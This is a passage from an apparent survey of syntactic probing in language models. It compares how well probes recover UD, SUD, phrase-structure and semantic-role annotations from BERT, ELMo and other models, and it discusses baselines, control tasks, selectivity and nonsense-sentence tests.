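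A short program that sees the whole tree can apply the conversion rules, but a structural probe may be unable to, because it computes each distance from the vectors of just two words. In UD, *dog* and *chased* are one link apart in both *the dog chased the cat* and *the dog has chased the cat*. In SUD, they are one link apart in the first sentence and two in the second, because *has* comes between them in the tree. A model's vectors might record only each word's identity and its position in the UD tree, with *dog* and *chased* each having the same vector in both sentences. The probe would then return the same distance both times and get at least one of the SUD distances wrong. A nonlinear probe would have the same problem, since the two vectors do not show whether there is an auxiliary.

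The vectors in a real model depend on the whole sentence, so those for *dog* and *chased* may well carry some information about *has*. A linear probe can find the SUD distances only if that information lies in a direction that lengthens the distance between the two words by the right amount under the same matrix $B$ in every sentence. The conversion rules don't guarantee this for SUD, or the corresponding arrangement for UD.

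## Probing the same models with rival treebanks

In 2020, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether a linear probe recovers UD and SUD trees equally well from the same hidden states in 13 languages. The probe recovered UD trees better in most of the languages, but it is unclear whether the difference comes from the models or from the probe.

### UD and SUD in 13 languages

Kulmizev and colleagues took one UD treebank per language and its SUD conversion, so the sentences were identical and only the trees differed. The languages were Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swedish and Turkish. They probed multilingual BERT, a single 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and separate ELMo models for each language, each trained on 20 million words. They trained probes on each layer and on a learned weighted average of all the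 layers.

They scored the directed trees that their algorithm builds from the distance and depth probes, so an error in either probe can give a word the wrong head. UD and SUD differ both in which words they link and in the direction of the links, so a lower UAS for one of them may come from errors in the distances, the depths or both.

BERT reached a UAS of 79 or more in some languages, while ELMo's best score was 65, for Hindi. BERT's best single layers were 7 and 8, but the weighted average usually did better. Averaged over languages, UD scored higher from layer 3 of BERT and layer 2 of ELMo onward. The difference was 3 points at BERT's layer 7 and 4 points in the weighted average. It was statistically significant for the weighted averages of both models.

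The average combines very different results across languages. In Italian and Japanese, UD led by 10 points or more. In Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, it had no such lead. SUD did better in these languages in some layers, mainly the first four and last two of BERT, but its advantage shrank in layers 7 and 8, where both formalisms scored highest.

The figures for Turkish are inconsistent. Kulmizev and colleagues list it among the languages without a preference for UD, and later among those with a preference for SUD. But when they discuss treebank size, they report BERT scores for Turkish of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD. The same scores appear in the published conference version. They are probably a mistake, because a nine-point gap would be surprising between two sets of trees that are so alike. Prepositions, postpositions and auxiliaries, where the trees differ, make up only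 about 5% of the words in the Turkish treebank. It is safest not to count Turkish as evidence for either formalism.

Even where UD trees are easier to decode, SUD trees may be almost as decodable. In Russian, BERT's scores were 71 for UD and 69 for SUD. A researcher who had only the SUD treebank could have concluded from the score of 69, by the usual reasoning, that BERT encodes SUD trees.

### Treebank size and parsing difficulty

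The treebanks range from 3,664 sentences for Turkish to 48,814 for Russian. To see whether size affected the comparison, Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences and retrained the probes. Scores for the largest treebanks fell a little in some layers, but the gap between UD and SUD hardly changed.

SUD trees might also be harder to predict by any method. To test this, Kulmizev and colleagues trained a full parser, UDify, on both versions of the treebanks. UDify adjusts BERT's weights during training and has a much more powerful tree predictor than a structural probe. Its average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When the label on the link also had to be right, SUD was slightly ahead, at 86.8 against 86.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, which seemed to them to rule out learnability as the explanation.

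The result shows that a learner with enough capacity can predict SUD trees about as well as UD trees. A structural probe might still do better on one kind, because it can't change BERT's vectors and can only map them linearly. UDify may be flexible enough to learn the conversion rules itself, and it would then do about equally well on both kinds even if one fits BERT's original vectors better.

Research on parsers also gives no consistent ranking of the formalisms. Gerdes and colleagues reported that earlier parsers did better with function words as heads. *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) reports that parsers trained on UD mostly scored better than parsers trained on transformed versions of the same trees, and that measures of learnability and complexity are not enough to explain the difference. Which trees are easier seems to depend on the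 parser as well as on the trees.

### Function words and tree height

Kulmizev and colleagues then compared how accurately the probes attached words of each part of speech. The UD probes did better on almost every part of speech, and their lead was generally largest for function words such as adpositions (prepositions and postpositions), auxiliaries, subordinating conjunctions and determiners.

Some of this is unsurprising. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, UD attaches *from* to *room*, which is nearby and easy to find. SUD attaches *from* to *chased*, so the probe has to work out whether the phrase modifies the verb or *the cat*. But a UD probe has to resolve the same ambiguity to attach *room*. If the difficulty only moved from one word to another, nouns should be harder in UD by about as much as prepositions are harder in SUD. Kulmizev and colleagues found no such drop in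 accuracy for nouns.

The result for determiners is more puzzling, since UD and SUD both attach them to the noun. The probe evidently recovers even a link that both formalisms share less well when the rest of the tree follows SUD. A single matrix has to fit all the distances in a sentence, so a poor fit in one part of the tree can cause errors in another. We therefore can't attribute UD's lead to the disputed links alone.

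UD's lead is larger in languages with a higher share of adpositions, except in Chinese, which has few adpositions but still shows a clear lead for UD. Tree height fits the Chinese result better. The table shows the average tree height in ten of the treebanks.

| Language | Adpositions (% of words) | Height in UD | Height in SUD | Increase | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | 3.78 | UD ahead by 10 points or more |
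| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | 3.16 | UD clearly ahead |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | 2.26 | UD clearly ahead |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | 2.23 | UD clearly ahead |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | 2.07 | UD ahead by 10 points or more |
| Russian | 10 | 4.21 | 5.24 | 1.03 | 71 for UD, 69 for SUD |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 0.80 | no clear difference |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | 0.69 | closer to SUD |
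| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 0.36 | conflicting statements |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | 0.21 | no clear difference |

Across all 13 languages, the increase in tree height from UD to SUD had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's lead in UAS. A linear fit on height alone would therefore account for about two thirds of the variation in that lead between languages. Differences in average link length did not correlate significantly with differences in UAS.

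Basque and Turkish, like Finnish, often use word endings in place of function words, so the two formalisms differ less in these languages. Korean has such endings too, and its treebank leaves many of them attached to the content word. Auxiliaries are common in Basque, at 13% of words, and Kulmizev and colleagues speculate that their importance in the language makes SUD easier to probe for.

### Do the models fit UD, or does the probe fit shallow trees?

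The height result could mean that BERT and ELMo arrange their vectors more the way UD arranges words, with content words close to one another and function words at the edges. It could also mean that the vectors match neither formalism better than the other, and the structural probe just does better on shallow trees.

The probe's training loss gives some reason to expect the latter. UAS depends on picking out the linked pairs of words, which make up only 8 of the 36 pairs in the example sentence in either formalism, but the loss covers all 36. The longest path in the sentence has four links in UD and six in SUD. In a taller tree, more of the loss comes from distant pairs, and training has to trade accuracy on close pairs for accuracy on distant ones. Three results also support this. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy falls with the depth of the head, even within UD. Kulmizev and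 colleagues found that UD and SUD scored the same on sentences of up to ten words, and that the SUD probe fell behind as sentences grew longer. They also found that the SUD probe was slightly better than the UD probe at finding the root and the words directly below it, but got worse more quickly further down the tree.

The pattern across layers suggests that UD's lead depends on something the model computes. If shallow trees were always easier for the probe, UD should lead in every layer, but on average its lead appears only from layer 3 of BERT and layer 2 of ELMo. However, the lowest layers contain little information about context, so a probe there may do little more than link words that are near each other in the sentence. This would help SUD, which has shorter links on average in 12 of the 13 treebanks, and could hide an advantage for UD's shallower trees in those layers.

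The correlation of 0.82, the strongest result in the analysis, is consistent with both readings. SUD trees are taller than UD trees because function words become heads, so languages with a larger increase in height usually also have more links that differ. If BERT's vectors followed UD, the UD lead would be largest in those languages too. Where the two formalisms assign nearly the same trees, we should expect no difference under either reading. A better test would compare UD with a rival formalism whose trees are equally tall, or use a probe whose loss depends less on height.

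So far, the comparison supports a claim about the model and probe together, and a claim about the models alone would need further argument.

### The same probe with a different loss

A probe whose loss depends less on height already exists. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix $B$, with the same number of parameters, and changed only how they trained it. Their version is a simple parser of a kind called a structured perceptron. Write $t$ for the gold tree and $d_B(i,j)$ for the predicted squared distance between words $i$ and $j$. The loss for a sentence is

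$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(i,j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(i,j).$$

The first term is the total length of the gold links. The second is the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the tree the parser would predict. The loss is zero when the two trees are the same. The parser only has to make linked words close enough for the spanning tree to match the gold tree, and it doesn't matter how far apart the other words are.

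An example shows how the two kinds of training can give different results. In SUD, the tree for *the dog has slept* is the chain *the* – *dog* – *has* – *slept*. Here are two invented sets of predictions.

| Pair of words | SUD distance | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the* – *dog* | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *dog* – *has* | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| *has* – *slept* | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *the* – *has* | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
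| *dog* – *slept* | 2 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| *the* – *slept* | 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Prediction A only separates near word pairs from far ones. Its spanning tree is exactly the SUD tree, so its UUAS is 100% and its parser loss is zero, but its distances are wrong by 8 links in total. Prediction B's distances are wrong by only 1.1 links in total, so its structural probe loss is much lower. But its spanning tree is the sentence's UD tree, which links *dog* to *slept* instead of *has*, so its UUAS is 67%. A probe trained on SUD can therefore come close to all the SUD distances and still return the UD tree.

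Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using UD treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. On UUAS, the parser did better in seven of the nine languages, and in English it led by 11.1 points. On the other measure from Hewitt and Manning's 2019 paper, the rank correlation between predicted and gold distances, the structural probe did better in all nine languages.

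The reversal largely reflects what each method learned to do. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues built each method's predicted tree and counted distances within it, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommend UUAS, because researchers understand it better and no one has shown why the correlation should matter more. A reviewer objected that the parser's loss builds in the assumption that the answer is a tree, so the experiment can't show that the model discovered trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe also learns from trees, represented as tables of distances.

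For English, changing the loss raised the UD score by 11 points, more than twice the average gap between UD and SUD. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is UUAS on BERT's last layer and the other is UAS on better layers. Still, the change might add more or less for SUD, so a lead of 3 or 4 points could grow, vanish or reverse. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained only on UD. Running their parser on SUD as well would be an easy way to test whether the structural probe penalises tall trees.

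The choice of measure matters for the same reason. In the nine-word example sentence, UD and SUD share six of eight links but only a third of the distances, so a correlation over all distances would make their disagreement look larger than UUAS would.

### Phrase structure from the same kinds of model

UD's rivals also include phrase structure trees, which group words into phrases rather than linking them to one another. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) recovered full trees of this kind from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT. They used the Penn Treebank's original trees, with punctuation removed.

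Their probe uses three linear classifiers instead of measuring distances. For each pair of neighbouring words, it joins the two words' vectors end to end and gives the result to each classifier. The first predicts the type, such as noun phrase, of the smallest phrase that contains both words. The second predicts how much higher or lower in the tree that phrase is than the corresponding phrase for the previous pair. The third predicts whether the first word of the pair forms a phrase by itself and, if so, what type. Together, these labels are enough to rebuild the tree.

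Arps and colleagues scored the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are in the gold tree with the share of gold phrases the probe found. A phrase counts only if its type is also correct. RoBERTa reached 82.6, XLNet 80.5 and BERT 80.4, while a copy of BERT with random weights reached 51.4. RoBERTa's score stayed well above this baseline when Arps and colleagues replaced many words to make the sentences nonsensical. By the standards of the 2019 work, then, phrase structure is also decodable, and linear classifiers are enough to decode it.

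We can't tell from these scores whether phrase structure fits the models better or worse than dependencies do, because F1 on phrases and UUAS on links measure different things and the probes differ in design. Arps and colleagues compared the trees themselves, treating each word in the treebank's dependency version and all the words below it as a group. They found that 97% of these groups were also phrases in the phrase structure trees, but only 54% of the phrases were groups in the dependency trees. A probe that recovers the phrase structure accurately therefore recovers most of the dependency groupings as well, though not the heads. The reverse does not hold, so recovering phrase structure trees requires more from the hidden states.

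They also report that different models lead to different trees. When they trained the probe on RoBERTa twice, the two sets of trees agreed with an F1 of 96.3. But RoBERTa's and XLNet's scores on individual sentences had a correlation of only 0.52, and they conclude that the models make different syntactic generalisations. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the correlation measures whether the same sentences were hard for both models, not how many phrases their trees share. If the conclusion is right, though, the best-fitting formalism could also differ between models.

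A study of the same treebank in the same year reached a much less favourable conclusion about BERT. Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, describe a phrase structure tree by a single number for each word, which measures how high in the tree the word first joins the one before it:

$$d_i=\frac{h(t_{i-1},t_i)-2}{h(r)-1}.$$

Here $h(t_{i-1},t_i)$ is the height of the smallest phrase that contains words $i-1$ and $i$, and $h(r)$ is the height of the whole tree. Words have height 1 and their part-of-speech labels height 2. In *my dog is cute*, the numbers between neighbouring words are 1/4, 3/4 and 2/4. To rebuild the tree, we can cut the sentence at the largest number, which separates *my dog* from *is cute*, and then cut each part the same way. Roark and Hollingshead conjectured in 2008 that these numbers determine a tree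 in which every phrase has exactly two parts, and Niu and colleagues proved it. Many phrases in the Penn Treebank have more than two parts, so Niu and colleagues first had to split these phrases by rule, which makes the gold trees depend on one more choice.

Niu and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to write out the tree as a string of brackets and labels. They gave it different combinations of BERT's vectors, the Roark-Hollingshead distances and part-of-speech tags. In some versions, they replaced BERT's vectors with word2vec vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. The table shows how often the network produced a well-formed tree, and how often its brackets were exactly right, ignoring labels.

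| Input to the network | Well-formed tree | Brackets exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| word2vec | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| Distances | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| BERT and distances | 17.7% | 8.2% |
| Distances and tags | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| BERT, distances and tags | 18.1% | 5.5% |

They conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce all of syntax. The results with distances alone undermine the claim that BERT doesn't contain enough. Those distances provably contain the whole bracketing, yet the network got it right for fewer than 8% of sentences. So its failure with BERT's vectors can't show that the vectors lack the information. The evidence that BERT helps is mixed, because adding it to the distances and tags produced more well-formed trees but fewer exactly correct bracketings.

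Arps and colleagues used far simpler classifiers and obtained good trees from BERT, though they scored them with a more forgiving measure that gives credit for each correct phrase. Whether a probe appears to succeed can evidently depend on how the tree is broken down into predictions and how those predictions are scored.

### Rival formalisms for semantic roles

Changing the formalism can also affect conclusions about where in a model the information lies. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) showed this for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. Three formalisms label these roles differently. In *Mary bought a book*, PropBank labels *Mary* Arg0, the numbered role it uses for the most agent-like participant of any verb. VerbNet, which has about 30 general roles, labels *Mary* an Agent. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe and gives each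 situation its own roles, so it labels *Mary* a Buyer.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT on English and German sentences that annotators had labelled in all three formalisms. Their linear probe combined all the layers and learned how much weight to give each one, separately for the verb and for the participant. For participants, the probe relied mostly on the layers that also matter for dependency relations, whichever formalism it had to predict. For English verbs, it relied on those layers again with PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it relied on lower layers, which carry more information about the identity of the word.

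The difference makes linguistic sense, because VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on the verb's class or the type of situation it describes. But a researcher with only PropBank would have concluded that BERT handles this part of the task in its syntactic layers, while one with only FrameNet would have placed it in lower layers.

Probe results can differ even within one formalism. In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the German data, which other researchers had converted from FrameNet annotation. The roles had PropBank's numbered labels but were consistent within each FrameNet situation, and the probe apparently learned this pattern. The name of a formalism therefore doesn't always fully describe what a probe learned to predict.

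In English, accuracy was 96% for PropBank, 94% for VerbNet and 92% for FrameNet. This ranking is weak evidence of how well BERT fits the formalisms, because the probes chose among 5, 23 and 189 labels respectively. Comparing UD with SUD avoids this problem if the links have no labels, but the height results show that two prediction tasks with the same number of links can differ in difficulty.

### English, BERT and newer models

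No comparison of UD with SUD on a current large model seems to have appeared by late 2026. Chen and Chin probed 13 newer models, but they trained all their probes on UD and did not set out to rank formalisms. They compared sentence types under the same probe, and they argue that the probe's overall quality does not determine the direction or significance of the differences between sentence types.

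*Derivational Probing* (2025) also relies on one set of trees, produced by an automatic parser for English. It reports that BERT builds small structures such as subject phrases in lower layers, and the links between the main verb and its direct dependents in higher ones. The formalism determines which words count as direct dependents. The parser treats *were* as the root of *Her parents were music professors*, while UD would make *professors* the root and attach *were* to it. It remains open whether the order of construction would look the same in UD.

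The wider literature is similarly narrow. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of these studies, 69% tested only English and 91% included it. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Testing only English is a poor choice here because the gap between UD and SUD varies so much between languages. Graichen and colleagues also cite Alzetta and colleagues, who probed BERT with both dependency and phrase structure trees in 2022 and published a resource aligning the two in 2025, which would make it easier to repeat the comparison on other models.

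The review also found that studies of causal models almost never use probing alone. A causal model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, computes each word's hidden state from that word and the words before it. BERT and ELMo also use the words that follow. This difference could change which formalism fits better.

The sentences *the dog has fleas* and *the dog has chased the cat* are identical up to *has*, so a causal model computes the same vectors for *dog* and *has* in both, and any distance probe must return the same distance between them. In SUD, the two words are one link apart in both sentences, because *dog* depends on *has*. In UD, they are one link apart in the first sentence but two in the second, where both depend on *chased*. A UD probe must therefore get at least one of these distances wrong in every layer of a causal model. BERT can avoid the error because it can give *has* a different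 vector in each sentence. This argument covers only one kind of function word, and the error could have little effect on scores for a whole treebank, but it is a reason not to assume that UD's lead in BERT and ELMo carries over to causal models.

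## What baselines and control tasks rule out

When a probe recovers UD trees better than SUD trees, the difference may come from the model or from the probe, and so may a high score on a single treebank. A probe trains on thousands of gold trees, so part of its accuracy may come from that training, from word order or from familiar word pairs rather than from syntax the language model has learned. Researchers test these explanations by changing the vectors, the labels, the sentences or the language model's training text.

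### Baselines for the structural probe

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines, choosing features that would help train a parser but could not parse a sentence by themselves. One baseline uses no vectors and links every word to the next. The other three train the probe on simpler vectors.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | UUAS | Correlation with gold distances | Root identified |
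|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Nothing | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| Word vectors | ELMo's vector for each word, without context or position | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Decaying average | An average of all the word vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve for each word of distance | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Untrained network | The word vectors after a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% |
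| ELMo, layer 1 (for comparison) | Vectors from the trained network | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% |

Many gold links join neighbouring words, so a chain that links each word to the next gets almost half the links right. A UUAS of 50 is therefore no evidence of syntax. The word vectors score lower than the chain because they lack the words' positions, though they help in finding the root, which is usually a verb. Averaging each word's vector with those of the surrounding words gives a score only 3 points above the chain's.

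The untrained network is the most demanding baseline because it is the same size as ELMo's layer and also mixes information from the whole sentence. Its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. ELMo's 17-point lead over this network therefore comes from what ELMo's layer learned in training, not from the architecture, the words or the probe's own ability to learn. The inference is a little weaker for BERT, because the matching baseline would be an untrained BERT.

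Hewitt and Manning used only one formalism, but each formalism needs its own baselines. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, four of the eight UD links join neighbouring words, compared with five of the eight SUD links. The chain baseline, which links each word to the next, therefore scores 50% on UD and 63% on SUD. A probe with a UUAS of 80% on both would beat the chain by 30 points on UD and only 17 on SUD. The larger lead wouldn't show that UD fits the model better, because it may only reflect UD's longer links. Probes for both formalisms can beat every baseline in the table.

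### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept ELMo's vectors and changed the labels. If the vectors still identify the words, a probe with enough capacity and training data can learn any task from them, so high accuracy might show only that the probe has learned the task.

A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps in every sentence. Because the labels follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew each word's label from 45 tags, in proportion to how common the tags are. Dependency links need a different scheme, because the label is the position of the head and sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word one of three behaviours with equal probability: attach to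 itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Suppose the random draw for the example sentence assigns "first" to *the* and *cat*, "last" to *dog*, *chased* and *room*, and "itself" to *has* and *from*. Then *dog* and *chased* attach to *room*, *cat* and every later *the* attach to the first *the*, and the first *the*, *has*, *from* and *room* attach to themselves. These links do not form a tree. This is not a problem for Hewitt and Liang's probes, which predict each word's head separately and need not return a tree. The structural probe cannot use this control as it stands, because two words with no path between them have no tree distance.

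Selectivity is accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank with Stanford Dependencies. Their simplest probe for links is bilinear, meaning it scores each possible head by combining two words' vectors through a single matrix. Their larger probes are networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

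| Probe for dependency links | Gold links | Control links | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(Dropout sets random parts of the input to zero during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. Hewitt and Liang's running text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe without dropout, but their table gives that figure for the version with it.)

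The probe with one hidden layer learned the random attachments slightly better than the real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo, even though the bilinear probe scored lower. The contrast is sharper for part-of-speech tags, where a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%, but had selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. Hewitt and Liang found linear and bilinear probes the most selective, but larger networks were still the most accurate on attachments, so a bilinear probe may miss some of what ELMo encodes about trees.

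The bilinear probe found 79.9% of the heads even on an untrained network, with a selectivity of −4.3. The structural probe's UUAS on an untrained network was only 59.8. The two measures differ, but the gap suggests that it is much harder for the structural probe to succeed without a trained model.

Selectivity can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. On part-of-speech tags, the linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that the probe uses the word's identity to predict the tag.

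It cannot reverse a ranking of UD and SUD. The control links depend only on the words and the length of the sentence, so the two treebanks have the same control task. Write $A_{\mathrm{UD}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{SUD}}$ for the probe's accuracy on the two formalisms and $C$ for its accuracy on the control. With the same probe settings,

$$(A_{\mathrm{UD}}-C)-(A_{\mathrm{SUD}}-C)=A_{\mathrm{UD}}-A_{\mathrm{SUD}} .$$

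The control accuracy cancels when we compare selectivity on UD and SUD. It can differ very slightly between the two because Hewitt and Liang leave the root out of the scoring, and the root may be *chased* in UD and *has* in SUD. If the bilinear probe scored 89 on UD and 86 on SUD, with a control accuracy of 82.4 for both, the selectivities would be 6.6 and 3.6, and SUD would still be 3 points behind. Selectivity can show that memorising words doesn't explain either score, but it adds nothing to the comparison between them.

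### Objections to random labels

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a controlled baseline, but object that the control labels are too unlike language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model memorises each word's label and guesses the most frequent label for unknown words. A probe trained to predict trees might learn general rules from the treebank, such as attaching *the* to the next noun, and a control task without any rules doesn't measure how easily the probe can do that.

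*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, so the language model itself has to produce the linguistic label. The method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that small gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, yet the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The suggested fault is that the measure assumes accuracy on random labels depends on the probe alone. Each word has a fixed control label, so vectors that make the word easy to identify also make the control task easier. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers relies on this effect.

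Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tasks but measured description length instead of accuracy. They deliberately used a probe with two hidden layers that was known to have low selectivity, and report that their measure does not require tuning the probe to make it selective. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes many bits, which increases the description length.

Selectivity is still used, and readers can infer too much from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity supports this only in the sense that the probe is not just memorising words. If probes for UD and SUD were both highly selective, the same reasoning would imply that the model genuinely encodes both.

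### Nonsense sentences with intact syntax

A probe might also use meaning as a shortcut. Dogs often chase cats, so a probe could link *dog*, *chased* and *cat* without much information about the structure of the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the UD-EWT test sentences with invented words wherever they had one with the right grammatical form. *The dog has chased the cat from the room* might become *the plim has chased the vesk from the shoft*, which has the same gold tree.

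They trained two types of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both kinds of sentence. The first was the structural probe, scored by the correlation between predicted and gold distances, and the second was its parser version from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, scored by UUAS.

The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the best comparable baseline, which combined context-free word vectors with word positions. So meaning explains part of the score on ordinary text, but a substantial part remains when most of the content words mean nothing.

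The structural probe started with a smaller lead. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that doesn't use the words. It returns one fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the most common links between positions in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline in correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a simple chain.

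These drops do not show that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no such claim. A probe trained on ordinary text can learn to rely on meaning even if the vectors also contain purely structural information. Training the probe on nonsense sentences would be a fairer test, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words to do this. The models had also never seen these words, so their vectors for the nonsense sentences may be worse.

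Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes on nonsense sentences using only UD trees. Their invented words replace content words but leave auxiliaries and prepositions in place, so the usual conversion rules would also produce SUD trees for these sentences. UD links *dog* directly to *chased*, while SUD connects them through *has*, so UD scores might depend more on meaning and fall further than SUD scores. Running the test on both formalisms would show whether UD still scores higher without cues from meaning.

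### Word distance, depth and the variety of heads

The chain baseline shows how well a method can do by linking only neighbouring words, but a trained probe may also rely on proximity without reproducing the chain. To test this, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences from a small grammar. They used the structural probe and the Polar Probe, an extension that also encodes each link's direction and label in the angle between vectors.

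They first separated the subject from the verb with adverbs, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 points. They then put another noun next to the verb, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*. The Polar Probe produced more wrong analyses than right ones, often linking *moves* to *cat*. It made this mistake more often when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The problem was less severe in BERT, which uses the words after a given word as well as those before it.

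Accuracy also falls for links deep in the tree, but the distance between the linked words seems to matter more. In *The cat that the fox chases moves*, the inner subject and verb, *fox* and *chases*, are deeper in the tree than *cat* and *moves*, but they are next to each other. The probes recovered such inner links better than the outer ones. On the innermost link, distances between the raw hidden states did as well as the trained probes.

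Word predictability had little effect on probe accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to sentences with long or deep links. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's results are less encouraging, although an unexpected word differs from one the model has never seen.

The probes still did far better than a baseline that used only word distance, so proximity can't account for the whole score. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several reasons for the errors. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases the probe. The model may also encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or it may get the structure wrong itself.

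In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the UD and SUD trees both contain the correct subject link, *mouse* – *moves*, and neither contains *cat* – *moves*. The test therefore finds errors that count equally against both formalisms, but the biases behind those errors do not affect both equally. A bias towards neighbouring words should help SUD, which has shorter links, so it is unlikely to explain UD's lead. Difficulty with deep links should help UD, so it remains a possible explanation.

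The regression by Vigneaux and colleagues explained about 74% of the variation in accuracy between 42 relations in BERT-base. It estimates that doubling the typical distance between the two words lowers the share of links recovered by about 17 points, and that one more bit of variety among the heads lowers it by 8. The measure of variety counts similar words as nearly the same, so a relation whose heads are all verbs of motion has less variety than one with unrelated heads. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect. The same predictors explained between 61% and 75% of the variation in five models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

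The regression accounts for 74% of the variation in accuracy between relations. It does not explain why accuracy is high overall, so the 74% is not the share of the probe's accuracy that surface cues produce. The regression also doesn't show that distance and variety cause the variation, because long links often join two clauses, and such links may be harder because of their structure.

Still, the result gives a rough forecast for rival trees. In SUD, *room* depends on *from*, which is two words away and belongs to the small class of prepositions. In UD, *room* depends on *chased*, which is five words away and belongs to the large class of verbs. *From* depends on *chased*, three words away, in SUD and on *room*, two words away, in UD, so the two links total five words in SUD and seven in UD. If the regression applies to these trees, SUD should do better on such phrases. It may not, because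 Vigneaux and colleagues fitted it to English and Stanford Dependencies, but distance and head variety seem unlikely to explain UD's lead.

### Models trained on shuffled text

Another kind of control changes what the language model could have learned. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on text with disrupted word order. For one version, they shuffled the words of every sentence so that no word stayed in place. For others, they shuffled blocks of two, three or four words and kept the order within each block. They trained another version on words drawn at random according to frequency, which also removed information about which words occur in the same sentence.

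They then trained parser-like probes on treebank sentences in normal order and measured UAS. They also tested, without a probe, whether the model prefers the correct verb form when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Guessing gives 50% on that test.

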